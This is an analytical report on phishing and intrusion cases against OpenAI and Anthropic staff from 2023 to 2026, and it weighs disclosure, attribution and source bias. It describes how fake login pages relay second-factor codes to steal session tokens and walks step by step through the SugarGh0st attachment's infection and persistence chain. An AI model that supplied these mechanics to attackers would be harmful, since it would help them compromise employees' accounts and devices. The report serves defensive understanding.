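# Phishing and social engineering against AI company employees: the documented cases

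## Phishing, social engineering and what AI company staff can reach

Social engineering means deceiving or pressuring a person into giving access or information. Companies that develop advanced AI, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), are obvious targets because they hold valuable research and employ thousands of people who use ordinary email and chat. Still, only a handful of cases between 2023 and 2026 are publicly known, most of them involving OpenAI, and in some, how the attacker got in has never become public. OpenAI's large share of the cases may reflect what the company disclosed and what its staff told reporters as much as whom the attackers chose.

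Phishing is social engineering by message, usually to steal a password or install malicious software. Most phishing is sent in bulk, but spear phishing is written for a few chosen people, often with details from their work. Smishing is phishing by text message, and credential phishing uses a fake login page to take over the target's account. These three terms overlap, so a text message written for one engineer that links to a fake login page fits all of them. The lure is the story, document or false identity that gives the target a reason to act. Email is only one of the channels. The *Phishing Activity Trends Report* (2026) from the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry body, recorded a rise in scams by phone, email and social media in the second quarter of 2026.

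### How a message becomes a break-in

An April 2026 campaign described in Microsoft's *Breaking the code* (2026) shows how credential phishing works. The target received an email about a supposed breach of the company's code of conduct, with a PDF attached. The PDF contained a link, supposedly to the case materials, that led to a website the attacker controlled. The target first saw a CAPTCHA there and was eventually taken to a fake login page.

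The false page in such an attack records the victim's password and passes it to the real service, which asks for a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. The false page shows the same request and passes on the code the victim enters. The real service then issues a session token, a string of characters that the browser presents afterwards in place of the password. The attacker's server relays this traffic and keeps a copy of the token. Anyone who loads that copy into another browser can use the account until the token expires or the company revokes it.

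Asking for a second proof of identity at login therefore helps less than people often assume. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note in the RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that slightly more advanced social engineering can overcome the most common schemes. Physical security keys and passkeys resist these attacks better because the device ties its answer to the real site's web address, and a fake site has a different one.

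The other main route is a malicious attachment, such as a compressed folder holding a shortcut that looks like a document. When the target opens the shortcut, it displays a harmless text and, in the background, starts a remote access trojan (RAT), malicious software that lets an outsider control the computer and copy what is on it. The 2024 emails to OpenAI staff followed this pattern, as OpenAI described in *SweetSpecter* (2024). The intruder can usually also copy the browser's session tokens, so an infected computer tends to lead to stolen accounts as well.

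### What a staff account opens

Much of what employees can reach at an AI company is common to any company, such as chat, shared documents, calendars and personnel systems. The best public evidence comes from two security teams that broke in during 2026 to test the companies' defences, without deceiving anyone. Fadilpašić (2026), in *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, reported that the start-up Cathedral reached employee details and internal messages at Anthropic. The messages included discussion of advanced models, according to a Washington Post report that 凤凰网科技 relayed in *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026). Anthropic said the systems also held business contact details for some customers and partners, along with basic account records, but not what customers had written to its models.

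Staff accounts can also expose code. Researchers at the security firm Hacktron took over ChatGPT accounts belonging to OpenAI staff and could read a private code repository through them. People familiar with OpenAI's systems told the Wall Street Journal that the repository held the company's algorithmic secrets but probably not its models, as 中新经纬 relayed in *外媒曝：黑客用Anthropic的Claude入侵了OpenAI* (2026). Taking over a researcher's X account gives a fraudster an audience that trusts the researcher's name, but no access to the company's systems.

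Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and whoever copies them has the model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fills two terabytes, which would take about 44 hours to copy over a connection of 100 megabits per second. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* recommended that, from the second of its five security levels upward, companies keep weights only on servers, not on laptops. Where a company does that, a stolen laptop session is at most a first step towards the weights. Outsiders cannot check how closely a given company follows this advice.

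The 2024 report set out 38 attack routes, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. A follow-up by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, which RAND published on 20 July 2026, supplements the 2024 framework, and the earlier measures for protecting weights still apply. It keeps the 38 routes, adds six, and moves the focus from weights to "algorithmic insights", meaning the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better. The follow-up includes social engineering as one way of compromising existing credentials.

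RAND's experts rated social engineering against AI company staff as feasible even for the weakest class of attacker, roughly one person with some professional skill, a few days and up to $1,000. The rating is based on the judgement of about twenty specialists brought together around a workshop in May 2025, rather than on a count of incidents. They gave reasons specific to the field: researchers value openness, conferences give strangers a natural occasion to ask technical questions, and people who work from home can't check in person whether a colleague really sent an email.

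Unlike stolen weights, which are usable at once, a stolen technique is of little use to someone without the computers, data and engineers to apply it. But a well-equipped rival can use it in every later model. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months, according to figures cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. Some of these ideas can be explained in a few lines of chat. So even if a company says nobody accessed its weights, an intruder may still have read something of lasting value.

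### How far an attack got, and who noticed

Attacks that sound alike in a headline can differ enormously in what happened. Five stages put them on one scale:

- Sent: the attacker dispatched the message.
- Delivered: the message reached an inbox or phone that the target reads.
- Acted on: the target opened the file, followed the link, typed a password or wrote back.
- Account or device taken: the attacker could use the account or control the machine.
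- Material lost: the attacker copied something out.

Each stage leaves evidence in a different place. Mail filter logs show whether the first two stages occurred, but only for the company's own addresses. To learn whether an attacker took over an account, investigators have to check sign-in records or examine the device. Loss is the hardest to establish, because copying data leaves the original in place, and a finding of "no evidence" is only as reliable as the logs it is based on.

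Suppose an attacker writes to ten researchers at an AI company, eight at their work addresses and two at private ones. The company's filter stops all eight work messages. The two private ones arrive, and one recipient opens the attachment on a home laptop that is also logged in to the company's chat. On the scale above, that is ten sent, two delivered, one acted on, one device taken, and an unknown amount lost. The company can truthfully announce that it blocked every message sent to its systems, even though it blocked only 80% of the campaign and the attacker got in.

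The filter still reduced the risk. If recipients open one delivered message in ten, the attacker has a 19% chance of at least one success with two deliveries (1 − 0.9²), compared with 65% with ten (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Whether an address is corporate or personal matters for the 2024 emails, which OpenAI staff received at both.

Some attacks skip the early stages at the company because the attacker deceives someone who works elsewhere. In April 2026, OpenAI urged users to update its Mac apps after someone tampered with axios, an outside code library (OECD, *OpenAI Issues Urgent Security Update for Mac Apps After Supply Chain Attack*, 2026). Filters on OpenAI's own email could not have caught this attack.

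It also matters whether an attack was detected by an alert employee, the company's own monitoring, a security vendor or a friendly outsider, because each implies something different about the attacks nobody has heard of. OpenAI learned of the 2024 campaign from an outside tip. A company that depends on tips will miss the campaigns that no outsider sees.

### Three kinds of source and their biases

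Most of what the public knows comes from the targeted company, from a security vendor or from a leak to the press.

The attacked company has the best evidence because it holds the logs and can question its staff, so claims about the later stages of an attack depend largely on its account. It also has customers, investors and regulators to reassure, and it chooses when and how to disclose the attack. After tampered code infected the devices of two OpenAI employees in May 2026, OpenAI wrote that the intruders had reached a "limited subset" of its internal code repositories, as quoted in The Hacker News' *TanStack Supply Chain Attack Hits Two OpenAI Employee Devices, Forces macOS Updates* (2026). The statement is probably accurate, but it doesn't give the number of repositories.

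Security vendors see attacks across many customers, so their reports are good evidence of what an attacker sent but poor evidence of what happened after someone clicked. Proofpoint, whose reports underlie two of the cases, sells email protection and benefits commercially from serious threats. Vendors also withhold their customers' names. In May 2024 Proofpoint wrote of fewer than ten people connected to a single leading American AI organisation without naming it. Firms that break into systems to demonstrate weaknesses have a similar commercial interest. Anthropic accused Cathedral, which sells AI security tools, of overstating the national-security significance of its findings, though Anthropic had its own reasons to play them down.

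Many news articles repeat the same vendor report, so they add less confirmation than their number suggests. Reuters, however, independently identified one of the targets in Proofpoint's 2026 findings, the former White House official Alex Engler, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts* (2026).

AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) relies on five people familiar with the matter, who said staff had raised security concerns before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Leaks can reveal what a company preferred to keep quiet, but readers cannot tell how much such sources saw firsthand or whether they left on bad terms.

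### Group names and attribution

Attribution is a judgement about who is behind an attack, stated with more or less confidence. Analysts first cluster attacks that share a server, a piece of malware or a habit of phrasing, and give each cluster a name. Each vendor sees a different set of attacks and clusters them differently, so one group can end up with many names. Paganini (2025), in *China-linked APT41 targets government, think tanks, and academics*, lists sixteen other names for APT41.

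OpenAI calls the sender of the 2024 emails SweetSpecter, and Proofpoint calls it UNK_SweetSpecter. Cisco Talos, the research arm of a network equipment maker, uses the name SneakyChef for attacks with the same malware. Some labels reflect a judgment about nationality, such as "CARP", which Citizen Lab's *Tall Tales* (2026) reserves for actors with a link to China. Others are serial numbers, such as Proofpoint's TA419 or the GTG-20006 in Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026).

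Attributing a cluster of activity to a country takes further evidence, which is usually circumstantial. Proofpoint tied TA419 to China by its malware, internet infrastructure and choice of targets, which matched Chinese intelligence priorities. Anthropic linked GTG-20006 to Russian state espionage on similar grounds, and also because an operator spoke Russian and the activity was consistent with earlier public reporting.

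None of these signs is strong alone. Groups share malware, anyone can rent a server, and the choice of targets shows who would want the information but not who took it. The case is stronger when several kinds of evidence agree, but agreement between companies is weaker evidence than it seems because they read and cite one another. OpenAI relied on the assessment of an unnamed "credible source" to identify SweetSpecter.

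Proofpoint confirmed traces of Chinese-language operators in the 2024 emails but found nothing else to strengthen the attribution, and it declined to tie the campaign to a specific state objective with high confidence. Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026) uses the term "China-aligned", which does not name a government body. The operators may be contractors. Citizen Lab raised that possibility about a phishing group that seemed to focus only on getting into email accounts. Beijing has long denied carrying out cyberespionage.

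### The cases

Attackers usually try to deceive AI company staff, but in the last case in the table they posed as an Anthropic employee, among other identities, to reach policy researchers elsewhere, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *China-linked hackers posed as former US officials*. Proofpoint put the number of targets at fewer than ten, according to The News International's *Chinese hackers impersonate US official to gather intelligence on AI policy* (2026).

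| Date | Case | People approached | Channel | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | OpenAI's internal discussion forum | Not public | Not public | Press leak |
| 2023–2024 | X accounts of OpenAI staff and newsroom | The account holders | Account takeover on X | Press, and the posts themselves |
| May 2024 | SweetSpecter emails | Fewer than ten people tied to OpenAI | Email, work and private | Vendor, then company |
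| November 2025 | Mixpanel, a data analytics supplier to OpenAI | Mixpanel staff, number not public | Text message | Both companies |
| Disclosed April 2026 | axios | A developer outside OpenAI | Tampered code library | Company |
| May 2026 | TanStack | Nobody at OpenAI | Tampered code library | Company |
| July 2026 | False Anthropic employee (TA419) | Fewer than ten AI policy experts | Email | Vendor |
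| July 2026 | Hacktron at OpenAI | Nobody | Software flaws | The intruders and the company |
| October 2026 | Cathedral at Anthropic | Nobody | Flaws in outside business software | The intruders and the company |

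## The 2023 breach of OpenAI's internal discussion forum

Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details of how the company designs its AI. The New York Times made the breach public on 4 July 2024, citing two anonymous sources familiar with the incident. Neither the Times nor any of the outlets that followed up the story explained how the hacker got in, so their reports don't establish that phishing was involved.

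### What the hacker took

The Times report, which also ran as the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024), describes an online forum where employees talked about OpenAI's latest technologies. The hacker copied details from those discussions but did not reach the systems on which OpenAI develops and stores its models. A photo caption in The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), another copy of the same report, adds that the breach did not reveal the code behind those systems. The Times did not report what software the forum used, how long the hacker had access, or how many posts the hacker copied.

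Most of the later coverage adds no confirmation. The Reuters article *OpenAI's internal AI details stolen in 2023 breach, NYT reports* (Dey and Timsina, 2024) credits every detail of the breach to the Times and notes that OpenAI did not immediately respond. OpenAI did respond to two other outlets. In *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach* (2024), a spokesperson told Fox Business that the company had "identified and fixed the underlying security issue" and had told its board and employees the year before. *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024) quotes a nearly identical statement.

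OpenAI has confirmed that there was a breach and that it informed the board and staff, but it did not confirm what the hacker took. The claim that the hacker never reached the models also comes from the two anonymous sources. Fox Business attributes that claim to OpenAI in a caption, but to the Times in the article below it.

### The missing entry method

OpenAI's statement that it fixed an "underlying security issue" is the closest thing to a public explanation of the breach. The phrase fits a software flaw or a badly configured service slightly better than a deceived employee, since a company can fix a flaw outright. But a spokesperson might also use it if an attacker had phished a password and the issue OpenAI fixed was the forum's lack of two-factor authentication. The hacker could also have used a password that an employee had reused on another site, or an old account that nobody had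 closed.

If the hacker deceived an employee, this is the only case in the table above in which deceiving an AI company's own staff is known to have led to the loss of research material. If the hacker used a software flaw, the breach is more like Hacktron's entry into OpenAI in 2026, and training staff to spot suspicious messages would not have prevented it. Until OpenAI or someone else with direct knowledge explains how the hacker got in, the case shouldn't count as an example of successful phishing.

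### Whom OpenAI told

OpenAI's executives told employees about the breach at an all-hands meeting in the company's San Francisco offices in April 2023. They also told the board. Fox Business reports that they did so at the same meeting, but the Times does not say when. The executives did not tell the public, the FBI or any other law enforcement agency.

The two sources told the Times that OpenAI's executives kept news of the breach from the public because the hacker had stolen no information about customers or partners. The sources said the executives also saw no danger to national security, since they believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to any foreign state.

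The first reason concerns who had been harmed. An announcement would have done little for customers whose data was safe, since they had nothing to change or watch for. It would have helped other AI companies more, because they could have checked their own forums.

The second reason depends on an attribution that nobody outside OpenAI can assess. The executives may have had good evidence, such as a name or a confession, but none of it is public. "No known ties" is also a weak finding when the company has only its own logs to check. OpenAI gave up its best chance of testing its belief when it didn't call federal investigators, who could have compared the intrusion with others. A private individual can also sell what they take to a government or anyone else.

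The breach made some employees fear that foreign adversaries such as China could steal AI technology that might eventually endanger US national security, and they asked how seriously OpenAI was treating security. If one person acting alone could read the forum, a well-funded intelligence service presumably could too, whether by the same route or another. That argument applies even if the 2023 hacker had no foreign ties. Both the executives and the employees could be right, because the executives were judging the damage from this breach and the employees were worried about a future one.

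The Times supported the fear by citing June 2024 testimony to Congress in which Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, discussed Chinese hackers who had used the company's systems to attack federal networks. That attack shows that Chinese hackers were able and willing to go through American technology firms, but it isn't evidence about OpenAI.

Federal and California law bar OpenAI from excluding people because of their nationality, so it could not respond to the breach by keeping foreign nationals out of sensitive jobs. Policy researchers also told the Times that shutting out foreign talent could significantly slow American AI. Matt Knight, then OpenAI's head of security, said the company needed the best minds and that this "comes with some risks". The remaining option is to limit what each employee's account can access.

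### Aschenbrenner's memo and dismissal

The Times reported that after the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner sent OpenAI's board a memo arguing that the company was not doing enough to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which researched how to control AI systems more capable than people.

Aschenbrenner gave his own account a month before the Times report, in the podcast interview *Leopold Aschenbrenner* with Patel. He said he wrote the memo in 2023 because he thought OpenAI's security was "egregiously insufficient" to protect model weights and key algorithmic secrets from foreign actors. He first showed it to a few colleagues and a couple of leaders, most of whom called it helpful. After what he described as a major security incident a few weeks later, he gave the memo to a couple of board members.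 The board apparently pressed management about security, management was unhappy with him, and he received an official warning from HR. By his account, someone in HR told him it was racist to worry about spying by the Chinese Communist Party.

OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in the spring of 2024. Woo and Palazzolo of The Information reported that the company had dismissed him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, and that it was unclear what they had leaked. Aschenbrenner told Patel that the supposed leak was a brainstorming document on safety and security. He had shared it with three outside researchers for feedback, after removing a reference to a future computing cluster, and said this was normal practice at the time. When he pressed the company to name the confidential part, it pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence, or AGI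 (AI that can do anything a human brain can), by 2027–2028. Morris (2024), in *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases*, reports instead that the alleged leak went to journalists.

Aschenbrenner also said that the company told him explicitly that the memo was a major reason for his dismissal, and that he would only have been warned this time if he had not already received a warning. OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told the Times that the company appreciated the concerns he had raised and that "this did not lead to his separation". She added that OpenAI disagreed with many of his later claims, including his descriptions of its security. OpenAI did not respond to Transformer's request for comment on *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*.

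Outsiders cannot settle the dispute, and neither side is neutral. OpenAI had its reputation to protect. Aschenbrenner was launching an investment firm and released a series of essays on the future of AI on the day of the interview. He had turned down nearly $1 million in equity rather than sign the agreement that came with it, which left him free to talk but doesn't make his memory more reliable. The two accounts overlap more than readers of the headlines might expect, since he agrees that leaking was the main reason OpenAI gave employees for firing him.

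The dates are a bigger problem. OpenAI told staff about the forum breach in April 2023, and Bourgeois said the company had dealt with it and informed the board before Aschenbrenner joined. (The Star's copy of the report omits this statement.) But Aschenbrenner described an incident that happened a few weeks after he wrote a memo as an employee. The Times took his remark as an allusion to the forum breach. He may have meant a different incident, or either he or the company may have the order of events wrong. Morris wrote that the breach led Aschenbrenner to send the memo, whereas the Times said only that he sent it after the breach.

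### What forum talk is worth to a thief

The theft of internal discussions can seem less serious than the theft of software. Patel raised a similar objection with Aschenbrenner. He suggested that if the important ideas are simple enough to fit on the back of a napkin, rivals should be able to work them out themselves, and if they consist of a gifted researcher's intuition, there is nothing to copy.

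Aschenbrenner answered by dividing the knowledge into three layers. The first is the basic approach, such as training a model to predict the next word in text from the whole internet. This takes only a moment to explain. The second is the many details that decide whether the approach works. The third is the practical engineering of very large training runs, which people mostly learn by doing. He expected Chinese companies to manage the engineering on their own. A discussion forum is a good place to find the first two layers, because colleagues there tell one another what they tried and what failed.

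He estimated that better algorithms add half an order of magnitude a year, a factor of about 3.2 (10^0.5). This roughly agrees with RAND's figure of a halving every eight months, which is a factor of about 2.8 a year (2^1.5). At his rate, a two-year lead is worth as much as a computing cluster ten times larger, and a four-year lead as much as one a hundred times larger. Such a lead exists only if the techniques stay secret. Aschenbrenner noted that AI companies had until recently published most of theirs, which left much less to steal.

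There were good reasons at the time to think the theft mattered little. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told the Times in June 2024 that her company's latest technology would probably not be hugely harmful if someone else had it, though it might speed up a bad actor later on. The Times also cited studies by OpenAI, Anthropic and others that found AI not significantly more dangerous than search engines. This evidence helps explain the executives' calm, but it applies better to the models of 2023 and 2024 than to techniques, which outlast any one model. The Times gave no example of what the forum posts contained, so their value is hard to judge.

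### How much one account could open

A Reuters investigation from November 2026, carried by AsiaOne, gives the clearest picture of what an intruder might have found inside OpenAI. Reuters published it after OpenAI disclosed that someone had planted a recording device in an executive conference room. Its five sources described years of internal complaints about security, some older than the forum breach. One lasting concern was how widely information was available.

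OpenAI kept most of its code in a single shared repository, or monorepo. Anyone with access to the code could see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. Companies often like this arrangement because engineers can reuse and repair one another's code without asking for permission, but an attacker who takes over one engineer's account can see roughly as much as that engineer.

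The sources also said that OpenAI had kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, a service for storing code, and on Slack, a workplace chat service. This documentation may be more convenient for a thief than the code, since it describes in plain language what a program is for and whether it worked. Reuters did not connect the documentation to the 2023 forum, and any claim that the hacker saw it would be a guess.

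The repository was large, dense and complicated, which may have deterred some attackers. In 2023, an intruder would have had to know what to look for or spend a long time reading, but in 2026 an intruder can copy everything and use an AI agent to search it.

Radar Digital's *OpenAI* (2026), a summary of the investigation, adds a complaint from three of the sources. They said researchers changed the internal tools that OpenAI uses to test its models, and that these changes did not always go through regular security reviews. OpenAI said it now carries out such reviews periodically.

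OpenAI disputed the broader description, saying that much of its most sensitive work sits in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the monorepo contains neither all of its code nor the model weights. One of the five sources agreed that the company has restricted access to sensitive work. The two sides may be describing different years, since former employees know the company as it was when they left and OpenAI was describing it in late 2026. OpenAI's reply does not rule out that an ordinary account in early 2023 gave access to far more than its owner needed.

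The reasons it took so long are a matter of opinion. After talks with leaders and the board, some staff believed that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote on X that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". Two years earlier, Aschenbrenner had told Patel that managers called security their first priority but did not act on it when basic measures required serious resources. These accounts all come from critics, and people who were content with the company's security had less reason to call a reporter. Tighter security does involve a trade-off, because every extra permission slows someone down. EconoTimes, in *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026), also relayed Reuters' point that relatively open research practices help these companies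 recruit and encourage creative work.

OpenAI spokesperson Elana Widmann said the company is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in defence. It had been adding to its security since well before the investigation. In 2024 it formed a safety and security committee whose members included Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency.

The largest step with a published figure came in August 2026, when Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive who oversees product development, reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to improve its security infrastructure, according to one person who spoke to Reuters. In its 2 November announcement, as EconoTimes reported it, OpenAI described 25% of its "product engineers" taking part in a security sprint. The two accounts may differ on duration, since a sprint is usually short and a reassignment could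 be permanent. The company also announced another sprint, with help from Cathedral, the start-up that had broken into Anthropic's systems the month before, and said it would raise its rewards for reports of critical flaws more than fourfold. It gave neither a start date nor the new amounts.

Moving a quarter of a group of engineers onto security is expensive, and a company would be unlikely to do it if it thought its systems were already well defended. But the move is evidence of OpenAI's view in 2026, after several further incidents, and only indirect evidence of the state of its defences when the hacker read the forum.

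### How far the attack got, and what the hacker wanted

The forum breach reached the last stage of the five-stage scale, loss of material. There is no information for the first three stages, which don't apply if the hacker never sent anyone a message. The hacker must have had some access to the messaging systems, but it is unknown whether this came through an employee's account, a device or a software flaw. It is also unclear who noticed the intrusion and how soon.

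The hacker's motive is equally unclear. None of the press accounts mentions a ransom demand, an attempted sale or publication of the stolen details. The hacker could have been looking for OpenAI's technical secrets, or could have been merely curious and taken whatever was within reach. The hacker may have taken discussions rather than models by choice, or because OpenAI's internal barriers prevented further access.

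The breach is therefore poor evidence that foreign governments were pursuing OpenAI's research in early 2023, even though fear of this dominated the reaction. Ilia Kolochenko, a cybersecurity lawyer Jackson interviewed, said state-backed groups and mercenaries were aggressively targeting AI companies. He may well have been right about the industry, but he offered no evidence that such a group was behind this breach.

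## The SweetSpecter emails to OpenAI staff in 2024

In May 2024, someone posing as a ChatGPT user emailed a small number of OpenAI employees and attached malicious software. OpenAI says the attempt failed. Much more is public about this attack than about the forum breach a year earlier, because a security vendor published an analysis of the email and its attachment.

### From an unnamed company to OpenAI

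The attachment first appeared in researchers' records on 8 May 2024. Proofpoint published its *Security Brief* on 16 May, according to Dark Reading's *US AI Experts Targeted in SugarGh0st RAT Campaign*. Proofpoint called the sender UNK_SweetSpecter. The company uses the prefix UNK_ for activity it has not seen often enough to assign a number.

Proofpoint first described a campaign against American organisations in academia, private industry and government service, and Dark Reading repeated that description. Further down, Proofpoint narrowed the targets to fewer than ten people connected to a single AI organisation. Both descriptions can be true if some of these people worked at a university or agency and had ties to the company. The narrower one is the better guide to the size of the attack, and it matches OpenAI's later reference to "a small number of our employees".

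Nobody named the targeted company at the time. Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* cited OpenAI's job ad for an insider risk investigator, posted the week before, as a sign that AI firms were paying attention to such threats, but it did not suggest that OpenAI was the target.

OpenAI identified itself as a target on 9 October 2024, nearly five months after Proofpoint's report (Fiegerman, 2024, *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees*). The identification is solid because OpenAI's account gives the same month, malware and attachment name as Proofpoint's, and OpenAI credits Proofpoint for the picture of the email.

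OpenAI did not explain the delay. It disclosed the attack in one of its periodic reports on the misuse of its models, so it may simply have waited for the next one. The wait did less harm than the silence after the forum breach, because Proofpoint had already published the technical details that other AI companies needed to check their own systems, though not the target's name.

### A user with a problem

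The email came from a free account. The sender claimed to have run into problems with an AI tool, which OpenAI later confirmed was ChatGPT, and to have put the details in an attached file named "some problems.zip". In Dark Reading's paraphrase, the sender wanted the recipient to answer some questions about the problem or forward them to the relevant "technical personnel".

This lure needed little preparation. The sender did not have to impersonate a real person or build a relationship first, and many people at OpenAI would have a reason to care about a fault in ChatGPT. The vague file name is consistent with a frustrated customer. But customers normally go to a help desk, and some of the emails went to employees' private addresses, which a stranger would have no obvious reason to know.

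The request to forward the questions may have been the cleverest part of the emails. If a recipient complied, an engineer would have received the malware from a colleague, and the attackers would not have needed to know who did what at OpenAI. They may not have known, since Proofpoint noted that almost all of the addresses in the group's campaigns appeared to be publicly available. A list of public addresses might not include the engineers with the most useful access.

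Earlier attacks with the same malware used lures suited to other targets. Cisco Talos first described the malware in November 2023. It had found a document in Uzbek about a presidential decree, which the attackers had probably emailed to Uzbekistan's foreign ministry. Decoys for South Korean targets included a fake Microsoft account notice and a copied news article about cryptocurrency.

### How the attachment worked

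Proofpoint found that the attachment worked in much the same way as one of the two infection methods that Talos had published. On a Windows computer, the attack goes through these steps:

1. The recipient opens the zip archive and finds a shortcut, a small file that normally launches a program but can also carry its own commands.
2. The recipient opens the shortcut, which starts a hidden script. The script contains the remaining parts of the attack in encoded form.
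3. The script opens a Word document that lists what appear to be ChatGPT error and service messages, so the recipient sees roughly what the email promised.
4. In the background, the script installs a helper tool that lets scripts use Windows functions normally out of their reach.
5. With the help of this tool, the script decrypts a remote access trojan called SugarGh0st and loads it into the computer's memory. Before this step, the trojan is present only in encrypted form, which makes it harder for antivirus software to recognise.
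6. The script adds an entry to the programs that Windows starts automatically, so the infection survives a restart. The entry's name imitates that of a genuine Windows component.
7. SugarGh0st contacts a server that the attacker controls and waits for commands.

In the samples from 2023, Cisco Talos found that SugarGh0st tried to reach its server every ten seconds. It first sent basic facts such as the computer's name, Windows version and drives. The operator could then record keystrokes, take screenshots, watch through the camera, copy or delete files, run commands and install more software. The program also looked for settings that Windows programs use to connect to databases. Dark Reading thought the likely purpose was to copy data and move to other machines.

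A passkey would not help at that point, since the employee would already be logged in. Screenshots can also capture internal chats and documents that the company encrypts in storage.

The earlier version of SugarGh0st could also erase the Windows event logs, which investigators use to reconstruct what happened on a machine. The version in the May emails accepted fewer commands, and Proofpoint did not list the missing ones, so it is unclear whether this version could erase the logs.

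The shortcut and the trojan work only on Windows, so a recipient who opened the archive on a Mac or a phone would have been safe from this attack.

### Ordinary tools and a short list of targets

Proofpoint did not consider the malware or the method of infection technically sophisticated. SugarGh0st is a modified version of Gh0st RAT. A Chinese group, the C. Rufus Security Team, published Gh0st RAT's source code in 2008. The helper tool had already been used in other attacks, and Proofpoint's records of that file go back to February 2022. The shortcut was nearly identical to those Talos had published six months earlier and had many of the same false timestamps.

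The attack was a fairly easy test of OpenAI's defences because Talos had already published detection rules for SugarGh0st along with its findings. By May 2024, a well-maintained filter had a good chance of recognising the attachment. Blocking it is weak evidence of how the same filter would handle new malware, or an email with no attachment that only tried to start a conversation.

SweetSpecter chose its recipients much more carefully than its tools. Axios described such a precise and limited phishing campaign as rare. Proofpoint observed that highly targeted campaigns may still rely on common tools to get in. Common tools cost little and reveal less about their user, and little is lost if a defender detects them. The group may also have had no better tools.

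Proofpoint thought the attackers probably wanted non-public information about generative AI. It based this on the AI-themed lure, the recipients' expertise, the small number of targets, and the attackers' interest in a specific piece of software and in technical staff. The lure is the weakest evidence, because a message about ChatGPT is a good way to approach OpenAI staff for any purpose. The choice of recipients and the request to reach technical staff are stronger evidence, but a spy who wanted ChatGPT users' conversations rather than OpenAI's research might have approached the same people in the same way.

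Proofpoint also noted that the campaign coincided with a Reuters report of 8 May about American efforts to limit Chinese access to generative AI. It suggested that such restrictions could lead Chinese-aligned hackers to target people with access to the technology. The restrictions are a plausible motive, but the Reuters report itself is unlikely to have prompted these emails, because the malicious files appeared the same day.

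The attackers had also made some preparations much earlier. In June 2024, Cisco Talos reported that someone had created the control server's web domain in March. The malware's internal version number, 2024.2, may stand for February 2024, since earlier samples were labelled with a month and a year. Talos saw lookups of the domain until 21 April, before the emails to OpenAI staff, so the group may have prepared the server for other targets or tested it first.

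### What OpenAI stopped, and what it could not see

OpenAI learned of the emails in May 2024 from what it called a "credible source", which it did not name. The source's security team had seen the emails going to both corporate and personal accounts. Proofpoint is the obvious candidate because it supplied the picture of the email, but the source could also have been Yahoo, whose security team Proofpoint thanked for helping with the investigation.

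After the tip, OpenAI's security team contacted the employees it believed the attackers had targeted and found that existing controls had kept the emails out of their corporate accounts. Apparently no one at OpenAI had noticed that a group of hackers had singled out its staff. That is not surprising, since a large company's filter blocks so much mail that a handful of messages does not stand out.

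OpenAI learned from the tip who was trying to break in and which employees they had targeted. Although the tip was not what protected the corporate inboxes, it led to an investigation that uncovered the group's ChatGPT accounts. OpenAI concluded that companies should share information about threats, and the case supports that conclusion.

OpenAI's wording is less careful about private accounts, which its filters do not cover. Its most precise statement is that its controls kept the emails from "ever reaching their corporate emails". Elsewhere in the same account, it says it blocked the emails before they reached "employee inboxes", which readers could easily take to include private ones. The summary in OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024), the full report in which the case first appeared, calls the phishing of both personal and corporate addresses unsuccessful.

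OpenAI did not say how many emails went to personal addresses, whether any arrived, whether anyone opened the attachment, or whether its security team examined employees' own computers. "Unsuccessful" could mean that the email providers blocked the messages, that the recipients ignored them, that someone opened the file on a Mac, or only that OpenAI found no sign of an infection.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the campaign did target private addresses. Proofpoint wrote that it had linked the recipients to one AI organisation through "open source research", meaning publicly available information. It would hardly have needed that research if the addresses had ended in the company's name. Yahoo also runs a large free email service, so its security team could have seen emails that corporate filters would miss. Neither clue is conclusive. Proofpoint, for example, may have chosen its words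 to avoid exposing a customer.

The private emails probably did no damage. The malware was already known, large mail providers also scan attachments, and OpenAI had spoken to the employees before it called the attack unsuccessful. But an employee's recollection is weak evidence against this kind of infection, because the decoy document is meant to keep the victim from suspecting anything. Examining the computer would provide much better evidence, and OpenAI does not mention doing so.

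On the five-stage scale, the corporate emails were sent but not delivered. For the private emails, only the first stage is certain. OpenAI's own statement is the only evidence that the attack did not reach the fourth stage, the takeover of an account or device.

The case also shows nothing about how OpenAI's staff respond to phishing. Employees who never received the email could not fall for it or report it, so its failure is not evidence that they were well trained or cautious. Only the behaviour of employees who received it in a personal account, if any did, would be informative. OpenAI does not mention any employee reporting the email.

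### What the group asked ChatGPT

While examining the servers and other infrastructure behind the campaign, OpenAI found a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that used the same infrastructure. Through these accounts, it could see some of the group's other work. OpenAI banned the accounts but did not publish how many there were or when it banned them.

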